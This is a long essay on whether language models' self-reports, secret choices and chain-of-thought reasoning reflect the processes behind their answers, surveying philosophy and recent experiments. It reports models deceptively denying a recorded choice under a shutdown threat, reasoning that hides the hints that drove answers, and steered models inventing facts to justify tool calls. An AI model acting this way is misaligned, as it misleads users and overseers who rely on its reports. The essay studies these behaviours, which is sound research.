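A speaker whose report is false or ungrounded may still be an agent, even if the report doesn't establish that. The split-brain patient P.S. wrongly explained why he chose the shovel, but his choice still responded to the snow scene.

Many agents can't explain what they do. Babies reach for toys, and a person who can't speak after a stroke can still decide to get out of bed. The spider in Frankfurt's example controls its own legs as it walks, but it can't report why it is walking. A test for agency that required accurate self-reports would exclude all of them.

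The same applies to machines. Suppose the coding assistant says it rewrote the parser because of the error messages, but experiments show that a comment in the code prompted the change. Its explanation is wrong, but if it ran the tests, noticed that one failed and corrected the mistake, that is still evidence of guidance. Likewise, a program that silently searches through possible moves before picking one might have a better claim to deliberate than a chatbot that gives a moving account of its doubts.

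An inaccurate self-report counts against agency only on accounts that give self-reports a role in agency. Anscombe and Moran, who treat stating a reason as partly a commitment, would give them a larger role than most of the accounts above do. If a system announced one plan after another and followed none of them, that would be evidence that its announcements don't express plans in Bratman's sense. The system might still have plans it never mentioned, or guide its actions from moment to moment without any plans.

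## Stating a reason as a commitment

If a colleague asks the woman with two job offers why she is clearing her desk, she can say at once that she is leaving for the smaller firm. The colleague had to watch her to notice that something was going on, but she doesn't need to watch herself to know what she is doing. Anscombe (1957) built the account of action in *Intention* around this difference, arguing that people know what they are intentionally doing without observation.

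Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. Someone who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question. In her main example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply to kill the people who live there. If the pump handle also clicks out a rhythm, and he knows this only because he hears it, he is pumping intentionally but not clicking out the rhythm intentionally, although he does both with the same arm movements.

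In Anscombe's example, a man could explain that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the household. Anscombe says that the point of setting out such reasoning is to describe an order among the things he is doing, rather than what goes on in his mind. He needn't have thought through the steps. On this reading, a woman who says "I took the smaller firm because I'd learn more there" is telling the listener what she saw in the job. Her explanation could be true even if she accepted on the spot without deliberating.

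Anscombe also compares a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. In the encyclopedia entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, Thompson (1998) explains the difference by how each man would correct a mismatch. If the list says butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A statement of intention is like the shopper's list, because the speaker can make it true. But once the shopper has eaten the margarine, he can't make it true that he bought butter. Someone who explains a past choice, even his own, is in the detective's position and can correct only his account.

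Anscombe denied that motives are causes, but Davidson thought that a reason explains an action by causing it. A listener may not need to decide who is right. If he wants to know whether the woman would have gone elsewhere for better training, he is asking about a cause. She may not know the answer, even if she knows exactly what she is aiming at.

### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Richard Moran makes a similar point about beliefs. When someone asks "Do you believe it's going to rain?", you look at the sky or check the forecast rather than search your mind for a belief about rain. Philosophers call this transparency, meaning that a person normally answers a question about her belief by considering whether it is true. Likewise, she may answer "What do you want to do tonight?" by deciding, rather than by discovering a wish she already had.

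She can also learn about her attitudes as an outsider would. For example, a patient might accept her therapist's evidence that she resents her brother, while seeing nothing in his behaviour to resent. Moran thinks something has gone wrong here, even if the patient is right about herself. McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, recounts Moran's thought experiment about a woman who perceives everything in her own mind with perfect accuracy but has no influence over it. She would have no more say in what she believed than a telepath reading her thoughts. For Moran, a person has authority about her beliefs because it is up to her what to believe.

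This explains why people can state their present views without looking inward, but it doesn't make them good sources on their past choices. A man asked why he picked a photograph may look at the face in front of him and consider what is attractive about it. His answer will be accurate if the same features attracted him earlier. But he can answer in the same way, and sound just as natural, if the experimenter has swapped the photographs. The people in Bem and McConnell's experiment, who reported their new opinion as the one they had held a week earlier, may similarly have considered the issue afresh and mistaken the result for a memory.

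### Interpreting oneself

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, rejects the idea that people have a special way of knowing their own attitudes. He argues that they turn on themselves the ability they use to work out what other people think. This interpretation is fast and unconscious, so people don't notice themselves doing it. (He expanded the account into a book in 2011.)

Carruthers accepts that people can introspect perceptions and mental images. A woman who hears the words "I'll take it" in her head is directly aware of the words, which gives her more evidence than Bem's observers had, but she still has to interpret them as a decision.

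The two views are hard to test against each other, partly because Moran mainly asks what gives a person's word its authority, while Carruthers mainly asks how self-knowledge works. Suppose a man hears a new forecast and immediately says he no longer expects rain. Moran would say the man considered the weather. But Carruthers can reply that he formed a new belief and simply expressed it, or that he interpreted a sentence in his head.

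Brain disorders could provide better evidence. If people use one ability to understand themselves and others, damage to it should affect both kinds of understanding. Some researchers have claimed that people with autism can know their own minds but have trouble understanding other people's, and that schizophrenia can produce the opposite pattern. A clear case of the first kind would count heavily against Carruthers, who defends his account against both claims. Moran's view fits such a case more easily, since someone can consider whether it will rain without being good at reading other people.

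Another test is to use misleading cues to change what a person seems to have done, while leaving his reasons for and against something as they were. Carruthers would expect the person's report of his attitude to shift, while Moran would expect it to follow the reasons, at least if the person is making up his mind. The studies of self-perception and choice blindness contain many of the shifts Carruthers would expect. Moran can reply that people in those studies were explaining something they had done, or had only weak views to begin with.

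*Elusive reasons (2003)* raises a more direct problem for views like Moran's. It uses social psychology to argue that people can author their attitudes and still lack authority when they describe them. A man may think carefully about his job, conclude that it suits him, and sincerely say that he likes it, then dread going in the next morning.

Both philosophers can explain why the people who chose between homes described their own weights better than observers who had seen all their choices. On Carruthers's view, the choosers had images and feelings that the observers lacked. On Moran's, the choosers could consider how bad traffic noise is, and so repeat the judgement that had guided their choices. Experimenters could test the first explanation by having people think aloud as they choose and giving the transcripts to the observers. If the observers then did nearly as well as the choosers,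 interpreting richer evidence would be enough to explain the choosers' advantage.

### Living up to a stated reason

McGeer agrees with Moran that people make up their minds, but she thinks they often have work to do afterwards. Believing something involves many dispositions to think, feel and act, and reaching a conclusion may not produce them all. A trainee pilot knows that in some conditions she should trust her instruments over her sense of balance. Under stress she may still follow her sense of balance, so a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot helps.

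For Moran, a person who needs such aids is partly alienated from her own attitude, since her reasoning should have been enough. McGeer thinks such aids can be part of a healthy mind. Her example is Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who loves Mary Garth but has pleaded his young friend Fred's case to her. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He confesses the temptation to Fred, partly so that Fred's knowing about it will help him resist.

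On McGeer's regulative view, a speaker who describes her own attitude takes on a commitment, and other people hold her to it. If her conduct doesn't match what she said, she can retract it, apologise, offer an excuse or change how she acts. She keeps her authority because she can make her words and actions match again, so she doesn't have to be right every time.

A stated reason can therefore be good evidence about later choices even when it is poor evidence about the past one. Suppose the woman joined the smaller firm because of her friend, but tells someone at a welcome lunch that she came for the training. Her new colleagues then expect her to care about learning, and she starts to think of herself that way. When the firm offers a demanding evening course, she signs up because refusing would be awkward.

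Imagine 200 newcomers like her, all of whom joined because of a friend. Colleagues ask a randomly chosen half why they came, and all 100 say it was for the training. Later, 60 of these 100 take the course, as do 40 of the 100 who weren't asked. None of the newcomers joined for the training, but a manager who hears one give that reason should still raise his estimate that she will take the course from 50% to 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

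The manager could then make the opposite mistake and take her enrolment as proof that she joined for the training. Some people do act on a reason they already had, but stating a reason can also lead someone to act on it. What she did before anyone asked why she joined, such as the questions she raised at her interview, is therefore better evidence of her reason.

### Consistency in a model's answers

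A language model's earlier statements stay in its input and can influence what it writes next. Kumaran and colleagues measured this influence by hiding a model's first answer from it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then offered advice from another model and let Gemma change its answer. The experimenters had invented the other model, including its answers and its accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it, or was blank.

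| How often Gemma changed the first answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, all kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Its own answer, contrary advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Its own answer, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it was shown. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the probabilities Gemma gave the two options, even though the answer added no information about the city.

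Kumaran and colleagues used invented cities to check whether the bias arose simply because text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. The prompt gave all of these cities' latitudes, and the bias was about as large as before. But it disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. They conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself.

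That last comparison is flawed because its prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the main experiment gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer. The warning might have made Gemma rely less on the visible answer, whatever its source. A cleaner test would use the same warning in both conditions. The models in the study are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

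### From consistency to answerability

Gemma gave an answer but no reason, so the experiment shows at most that Gemma tends to repeat itself, as a stubborn person also does. Someone who is answerable for a reason applies it to new cases, gives it up when it turns out to be bad, and can answer others when they point out that she has ignored it.

When GPT-4o could see its first answer, it changed that answer 0.7% of the time after blank advice and 83.8% of the time after contrary advice. The second rate was almost as high as when the first answer was hidden, even though some of the contrary advice came from a source that the prompt described as no better than guessing. GPT-4o wasn't defending a reason, because it kept its answer only until it met disagreement and then gave way to nearly any source.

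*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that training on other people's text gives models no obvious reason to treat "I" as referring to themselves. In human writing, speakers usually stand by what they have just said. Gemma may have continued that pattern, which would also explain why the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to someone else.

A defender of the regulative view can accept this explanation. McGeer thinks that people, too, learn to stand by their words from a shared practice, and she doesn't require them to detect an inner state first. On this view, the speaker's response to challenges is what matters, and Gemma did respond to some. It deferred to advice more often when the advice had a higher stated accuracy. In an easy task about even numbers, it changed its answer 74.5% of the time when the experimenters had replaced its correct answer with a wrong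 one, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place. But it could have corrected the wrong answer just by solving the problem again, no matter whose answer it was.

An experiment would provide a better reply. Suppose a model recommends the flat near the station, and the experimenter randomly assigns it an explanation that cites either the commute or the rent. The user then asks about two new flats, one closer to his work and the other cheaper. If the model acts on its stated reasons, it should favour the closer flat more often after citing the commute than after citing the rent, and this effect should be weaker when the prompt attributes the same explanation to another adviser. If the user says he will be working from home, the model should stop counting the commute. If he points out that a recommendation conflicts with the model's stated reason, the model should revise one of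 them or explain the exception.

A model that passed would be answerable in a limited sense, and its stated reasons would help the user predict its next recommendations. They would still provide no evidence about why it recommended the first flat, since the experimenter chose them at random. (Researchers have also trained models to give explanations that track changes in their behaviour, but a model could do that without treating an explanation as binding.)

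The commitment might also last only as long as the conversation. A new conversation starts without the stated reason unless the harness has saved it. If the woman forgets what she said at lunch, her colleagues can remind her. A model would need the harness or the user to supply the reason again.

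## Whether a secret choice exists before it is revealed

A choice can exist before anyone states it. If someone asks you to think of a number from 1 to 10, you can settle on 4, say "OK", and still have 4 in mind a minute later. Language models will play this game too. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The model replies "DONE", and when the user asks which number it chose, it answers "7".

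That is about as simple as a self-report can be, because it gives no reasons. But it makes the claim that the model chose the number before the user asked. Experimenters can check this by playing the game again.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described an early version of the test in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. It uses the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model is asked to think of the object, and the user gives up and asks what it was. The model names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had really thought of an object at the start. They suggest that many possible objects remain open throughout the game,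 and that each answer rules some out.

### Why identical runs can't contain different choices

Shkolnikov, the sole author of the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies the same reasoning to the "DONE" game:

1. The model's weights don't change during the game, so the text so far determines its state (apart from tiny rounding errors).
2. Every run contains the same instruction and the same reply, "DONE", so every run is in the same state when the user asks the question.
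3. The question is the same too, so the model gives each possible answer the same probability in every run.
4. Some runs produce 3, and others produce 7 or 8. Only the random draw of the answer differs between them.
5. If the run that produced 7 had contained a choice of 7 beforehand, it would have differed from the run that produced 3. It didn't, so it contained no such choice.

The argument depends on the text being identical across runs. If the model replies "DONE" in one run and "Okay, got one!" in another, the wording could carry information about the number. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could even encode its chosen object in the visible conversation.

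A model could also record its choice in reasoning text that the user never sees. If it writes "I'll take 4" there before replying "DONE", two runs can look identical to the user but contain different choices.

The argument also doesn't rule out a leaning that all the runs share. Suppose the model's state before the question already favours 7, and 60% of runs go on to answer 7. The model had not already chosen 7 in those runs, because until the draw they were no different from the 40% that gave another answer. If every run answers 7, the argument doesn't apply, because there are no differences to explain. The instruction may have settled the answer before the user asked, or the question may have prompted it.

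Researchers could look for a leaning in the model's activations before the question is asked, though a probe may only detect an answer that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the final answer, but reached 0.857 one token before it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) likewise found that the activations did not clearly indicate which of two documents a model would rely on until it was forming its answer.

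### Giving the model a choice to keep

Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on a version with ten numbered options. A script supplied the "DONE" and the answers to five yes-or-no questions, so every game had the same text. When the prompt only told the models to choose secretly, their later answers were spread across the options. In another version, the opening instructions added, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned about 99.9% of the answer probability to that option. When asked instead for the two-digit number listed at that index, they were right in all 160 cases.

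The models can therefore stick to a secret choice when they have one. But this test was fairly easy because the choice was written in their input and was secret only from the imaginary user.

Shkolnikov also let the models pick an option openly, by random draw, and added the result to the conversation. The models' later preference matched the drawn option in about 99% of branches (copies of a conversation that continue separately). When asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons for whichever option had been drawn. If one copy drew 3 and another drew 7, the model would give reasons for choosing 3 in the first and 7 in the second, although both copies had been in the same state just before the draw.

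Such an explanation can be partly true. "I chose 7 because it feels random" might correctly describe why 7 is a likely answer in every run, but it can't explain why this run produced 7 when another produced 3. Shkolnikov's scoring doesn't help show whether an explanation is partly true, because it checked only which option each explanation named. In a further condition, the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it, and the models gave that reason.

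Shkolnikov is careful to say that the results don't show that models can't retain a hidden choice. They show that a later report can't establish that a choice existed in a state that contained none. (The experiment was preregistered, although Shkolnikov retracted one secondary analysis after finding that it had compared the wrong records.)

### Answers that change during the game

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion from a similar game. They gave a model ten numbers or ten objects and told it to pick one secretly. A second model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had picked, so that the question wouldn't affect the main game.

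GPT-4o's answer changed on about 43% of turns in games with numbers and 23% in games with objects, even at temperature 0. Nearly every game contained at least one change, whichever model was playing. Luo and colleagues treat each answer as a measurement of the model's internal belief and conclude that the model's secret goal drifts.

Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no goal to drift. Repeated probes in the "DONE" game produced similar changes when the prompt supplied no choice, and almost none when it did. Luo and colleagues also found that the drift stopped when they put the selected target in the context, so the two papers agree on the main facts. Even a sensible player without a choice should show some drift. In Shkolnikov's games, the scripted answers eventually ruled out every option but one, so a player who had said 3 early on would have good reason to change its answer.

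Luo and colleagues reduced the drift by training a small Qwen model to keep its later answers close to its first one. Changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%. The model may have learned to retain a choice, but it could also have learned a rule for picking from the list, such as always favouring the first number. Such a rule would fix the choice from the start, but the choice would be the same in every run with that list.

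### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a choice without asking what it was. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked, "Is the number you're thinking of 1?" In other conversations they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player who has picked one number would say yes to exactly one of the ten questions. So the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1, even if the player picks a different number each time:

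$P(\text{yes to }1) + P(\text{yes to }2) + \dots + P(\text{yes to }10) = 1$

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models reported that they had thought of a number, then denied nearly every possibility. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating whether a guess would be right, and any single guess from 1 to 10 is probably wrong.

However, a total near 1 doesn't show that a model had chosen a number. A player who chose nothing and answered yes at random to a tenth of the questions would also score 1. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, answering yes to 7 in about 60% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. But the text before the question was the same in every trial, so the model couldn't have made a different choice in each. The total also depended heavily on how many numbers the model could choose from. It was 2.18 with three numbers, which means the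 model often answered yes to more than one, and 0.08 with twenty.

In another game, Huang and colleagues asked up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others by size, weight and so on. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, and GPT-4o did so in 173. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a stored choice. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 games when they named the object at each step and supplied the correct rankings, so most of its failures must have had some other cause as well.

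Consistency is equally weak evidence that a choice existed. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) tests models on a version of twenty questions in which a model loses if it contradicts itself, but a model can win by checking each answer against its earlier ones.

Huang and colleagues' last task was a mind-reading trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then shuffle and discard them as instructed until it is left with one that should equal a number it set aside earlier. Models that answered directly mostly failed, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, succeeded in all 150 trials. Because the researchers supplied the model's earlier replies, such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers", DeepSeek-R1 probably picked the numbers only when it worked through the final question. Its final answer could then be right even if the earlier replies were false.

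### Hangman with private notes

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) gave models somewhere to keep a secret. In one task, the model hosted a game of hangman, picking a word and telling the player which guessed letters it contained. In another, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, the experimenters copied the conversation. In one copy they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked about five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the secret revealed in the first copy. To pass, the model had to confirm that secret and reject the other four candidates, without having given the secret away earlier.

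| What the model could use | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation plus a system for retrieving earlier parts of it | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation plus all its earlier reasoning text | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation plus private notes, rewritten in full every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The ranges cover four open-weight models, with 50 games for each. The lowest scores in the last two rows of the diagnosis column are both from Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness in the visible conversation. Some models did worse when they edited their notes piece by piece instead of rewriting them, and one scored only 30% at hangman that way. Models generally did worse when they had to decide when to update their notes.

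Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation can't do this reliably. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "planet" and "puzzle", and the player guesses Z. The right answer is no if the secret is "planet" and yes if it is "puzzle". The model's input is the same either way, so it can't answer correctly in both cases. The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A model that used "planet" in every game could always answer correctly without storing anything, which is another case of the exception for shared leanings.

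In some products, a model can make a secret choice and lose it by the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played hangman with Gemini 3, whose interface displayed a summary of its reasoning. The model picked "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user asked whether the word had an A, the model reasoned as if the word were "JUNGLE" and said no. The standard chat setup discards reasoning text between turns, so the original choice was probably no longer in the model's input.

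When challenged, GPT-5.1 said it had no word in mind and that claiming to think of one was role-play. This was probably correct, but the user had asked it to say so if it couldn't see a word, so the admission adds little to what the experiment already showed.

In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), models wrote down their selected object at every turn. With no threat in the prompt, none of the three models ever denied all the candidates across copies of the same game. When the prompt included a threat to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in about 27% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception, which is more plausible here than in a game without notes because there was a recorded choice to deny. But the researchers scored only the yes-or-no answers, so a model that changed its note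 before saying no would also count as deceptive.

Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a way to compensate for the lack of working memory, much as a calculator lets someone avoid doing sums. That may be right about what a model can hold in its activations, but it doesn't matter for judging the report "I chose 4". If the model wrote down 4 before being asked and its answer depends on that note, the report is true and grounded.

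### Asking a person to think of a number

We readily believe a person who says she has thought of a number. Huang and colleagues describe asking such a person whether her number is greater than five. If she answers, they say, observers can reasonably infer that she has a number in mind, since she would need one to make the comparison. They add that she might be lying or might not have thought of a number. She could also say "no" on a whim and pick a number below six later.

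The argument from identical states doesn't apply to a person who says "OK" when asked to think of a number. Two people who both say "OK" can be in very different brain states, and so can the same person on two occasions. Her choice could be stored in her memory without affecting anything she says, but this doesn't show that she made one. Her answer may also be predictable before she has chosen it. People asked for a number tend to favour 7, as many of the models did, so a magician who wrote "7" on a card before anyone had thought of a number would often be right.

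One check is to have her write the number down and seal it in an envelope before any questions. If her later answer matches, she had chosen by the time she wrote. But the instruction to write may have made her choose sooner than she otherwise would have, and the note gives her a record, like the models with notes. Adding up the yeses across many people would avoid this, though a group who answered at random could still pass.

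Experimenters can't return a person to the moment after "OK" and ask again, as a user can with a model, but they could try to influence her choice after she has supposedly made it. They could ask many people to think of a number, wait for each to say "OK", then casually mention the number nine to a random half. If everyone has already chosen, the hint shouldn't make nine a more common answer. If it does, some people either hadn't chosen or were willing to switch. Some may sincerely believe they had nine in mind before the hint, like the people who claimed to have picked the red circle before it changed colour. The same test would work on a model. One with no recorded choice and no strong leaning would probably answer nine more often after the hint, while one with "4" in its notes should still answer 4.

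## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model with "4" in its notes only has to copy the number out. A chain of thought should do more, because the model works toward an answer in it and a reader can follow the steps. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process behind the answer, but they may have any of these properties in mind:

- The answer depends on the text, so a different text would have led to a different answer.
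- The considerations in the text are ones that affected the answer.
- The text is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that affected the answer.

Suppose a model tends to favour whichever flat is listed first. The station flat is first, and the model writes, "The garden flat has a 40-minute commute, which is a lot every day, so the station flat is better," then recommends the station flat. If an experimenter rewrites the reasoning to favour the garden flat, the model recommends the garden flat, so its answer depends on the text. But if she shortens the commute to ten minutes, the model cites the garden flat's rent instead and still recommends the station flat. If she lists the garden flat first, the model writes that a garden is worth a longer journey and recommends that flat. The commute made no difference to the recommendation. The order of the listings affected it by influencing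 the model's reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the order.

Experimenters can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They have to alter the prompt to test whether the considerations stated in the reasoning mattered. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes one such test. Experimenters change the factors in the prompt that the model described as decisive in its chain of thought, then check whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. It is harder to establish that the reasoning includes every influence on the answer, because experimenters can detect a missing influence by varying it but can't vary everything.

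Text that has only the first property may still help the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions Levy and colleagues' proposal to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state". On this view, it is more like the carried digits in a sum than a message to the reader.

### Influences missing from the reasoning

In the best-known early demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In one test, they put a few worked examples before the real question and reordered the options in those examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) for the real question as well, and wrote reasoning that supported it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reordering the options lowered accuracy by up to 36%, and the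 models' explanations never mentioned the reordering.

The result resembles that of the stockings study, but Turpin and colleagues could test the same model on the same question with and without the bias.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They added a hint to a question and looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. It also cites Chua and Evans, among others, who found that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, though far from perfect.

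With a rate that low, a reader learns little when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 20% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and never mentions one otherwise. A reader who starts out thinking there is an even chance that the hint changed the answer, and then finds no mention of it, should lower his probability only to

$(0.5 \times 0.8) \,/\, (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1) \approx 0.44$

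Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside three small models. They asked each multiple-choice question without a hint, then repeated it with a hint toward each option in turn. The hint was either an expert's opinion, an answer the experimenters had already filled in as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt that marked one option as correct. Filled-in answers were the most effective, and tags the least. The models switched to the hinted option more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. They rarely switched to an option the hint hadn't named, so the change in wording alone can't explain most of the switches.

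Mirtaheri and Belkin then set aside any reasoning that mentioned the hint. Before the models wrote a word, probes could predict which of them would switch to the hinted answer about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, could after reading all the reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. (A stronger reader might have narrowed the gap.)

Other probes predicted which option the hint had named. Their accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, fell to near chance in the middle, and rose again toward the end, when it was above 86% in two of the three models. This late accuracy was high even where the model had not followed the hint, so the hint was present in the activations whether or not it had changed the answer.

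Relying on a hint isn't always a mistake, since an expert's opinion is a reason to choose an answer. But if the model writes what looks like an independent derivation of that answer, a reader will think two sources agree when there is only one.

### Changing what the model wrote

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the model's written reasoning. They cut it short and asked for the answer straight away, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with filler. If the model gives the same answer with only half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need the other half. They found that how much models depended on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and that larger models tended to depend on it less.

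Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran two tests of this kind on five models of up to nine billion parameters. Each model answered two-option questions on four subjects: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. In one test, they replaced the reasoning for 50 correct answers per model and subject with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject, at most 20% of the answers changed.

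Replacing the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer changed many more answers. On anachronisms, every model switched its answer more than half the time, although writing out the reasoning had helped least on that subject. These models could answer without any reasoning but often followed a bad argument when given one. The question of whether an answer depends on the reasoning is therefore too vague unless we say what would replace the reasoning.

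Cox and colleagues point out another difficulty with inserting mistakes. A model that knows the answer to a simple question may ignore an error inserted into its written reasoning and answer correctly. It then fails the test of faithfulness, but most users would prefer its answer to a wrong one.

Comparing the effects of mistakes at different positions can also mislead experimenters about which steps produce the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Garcia tested models on school maths problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of the steps lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the middle third had no effect. Most of this drop came from changing the stated answer. When Garcia removed the line that stated it and corrupted the last third again, accuracy fell only from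 96% to 92%.

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The percentages are correct answers:

| Steps before the last line | Answer in the last line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% | 99% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The last line mattered far more than the steps, but the steps still had some effect. When the last line was wrong, correct steps raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-32B, relied on the steps much more. It followed a wrong last line only 1% of the time and got 94% of the problems right, compared with 30% when it saw only the question. It must have worked from the written steps on most of the problems it couldn't solve from the question alone.

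In these tests, the models mostly read solutions that somebody else had prepared. The tests show how a model gets an answer from finished reasoning, which may differ from how it reaches an answer while writing. Garcia reports that when the models generated their own reasoning, probes detected an early commitment to the answer in under 5% of cases.

Removing a model's reasoning can change its decisions for reasons unrelated to the reasoning's content. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at various points whether to speak or stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. This model speaks almost every time without its usual reasoning, so disrupting the format pushes it toward speaking. Mendi and Bent therefore compared the filler with the first half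 of the real reasoning. The real text brought the decisions closer to those the model made with its full reasoning, an effect they describe as modest but statistically reliable.

### Answers that probes find in advance

A model could reach an answer before it starts writing its reasons, just as the woman may have chosen a job before comparing salaries.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such early choices in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, and either called a tool or replied without one. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether it would call a tool. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model called a tool than to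 a random case where it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe separates the two kinds of case perfectly.

The best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set. Their accuracy fell early in the reasoning, then rose until it was almost perfect by the end. The predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

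To test whether this early signal influenced the models' choices, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average activations for cases without a tool call from those for cases with one, and used the difference to steer the models. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 11% to 79% of choices made with reasoning, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of steering. (The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%.) Steering with a similarly large vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

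In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark", but Qwen's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen replied that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it wrote in its reasoning that the user might want to use the volume function, and it set the volume to 100.

Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning. On one set of requests, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53, the main change was that Qwen invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. Steering away from tool calls more often produced hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen questioned whether it needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information.

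The written reasoning may still have influenced the choices in these results. The researchers applied the vector throughout, including while the model was writing its reasoning and making its choice, so the vector could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. The results for Qwen with its reasoning switched off give this some support. On one set of requests, steering toward a tool call at the strongest setting reversed 62% of choices with reasoning and 29% without. On the other set, it reversed 53% and 27%. If the reasoning had no influence, we would expect these rates to be closer, although steering also had more text to act on when the model reasoned.

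### Easy and hard questions

Cox and colleagues also trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning. The results for Gemma 2 9B show how the probes' success varied with the subject:

| Subject | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
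| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly on tasks where reasoning made little difference to the model's accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The other four models were also hardest to predict on that task, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.78.

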